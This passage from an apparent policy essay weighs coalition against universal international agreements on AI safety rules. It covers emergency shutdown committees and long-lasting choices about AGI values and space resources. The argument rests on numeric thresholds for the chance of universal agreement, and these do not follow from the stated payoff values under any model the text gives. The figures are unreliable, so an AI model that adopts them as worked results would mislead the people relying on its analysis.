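A safety rule is worth much more if it covers every country with a leading developer. Suppose a coalition's rule is worth 40 because Chinese companies ignore it, a universal rule is worth 80, and the fallback is worth 20. Inclusion is then better if q, the chance of agreeing on a universal rule, exceeds 0.27. If the smaller group includes China and its rule is worth 70, q must exceed 0.67. Adding China provides most of the benefit of a universal rule, so an agreement between the main AI powers may be worth having before the rest of the world is ready.

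Countries outside a small group of powers still matter, because developers can move to them and their people bear some of the risk. Governments can adopt safety rules piece by piece, so they don't have to choose between a small group and a universal body. A few powers could start testing models while a universal body worked on common definitions and accident reports. The smaller group would need to let other countries change its tests later, or those countries would be joining a system they had no part in designing.

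### Emergencies

Inclusion adds little in an emergency, because an assembly's decision to switch off a data centre would be hardly better than the same decision by a small committee. If V is 75 and W is 70, q would have to exceed 0.73, and no assembly of 193 countries could achieve that within hours.

All countries can still have a say by authorising such a committee in advance and dismissing officials who misuse its power. Hale and Koenig-Archibugi mention scholars who see international institutions as roughly like courts or central banks, which serve democracies partly because they are shielded from direct public pressure. An emergency committee fits that description fairly well if its orders expire.

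### Long-lasting choices

The case for inclusion is strongest for choices about AGI's permanent values or ownership of space resources. Including everyone is highly valuable for these choices, and a few years of talks do little harm if nobody has to decide yet. If leaving such a question open is worth 65 and a coalition's settlement is worth 70, the chance of universal agreement, q, needs to exceed only 0.11 for the attempt to be worthwhile.

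All of this depends on whether governments can keep the question open. If an AI company's temporary specification would become permanent while they negotiated, the fallback might be worth only 5, and q would have to exceed 0.55. In that case, a coalition that acted first could make inclusion more practical by giving every specification an expiry date and banning permanent claims in space. Its members would also have to accept limits on their own power to settle these questions, including after AGI had made those members much stronger than everyone else.
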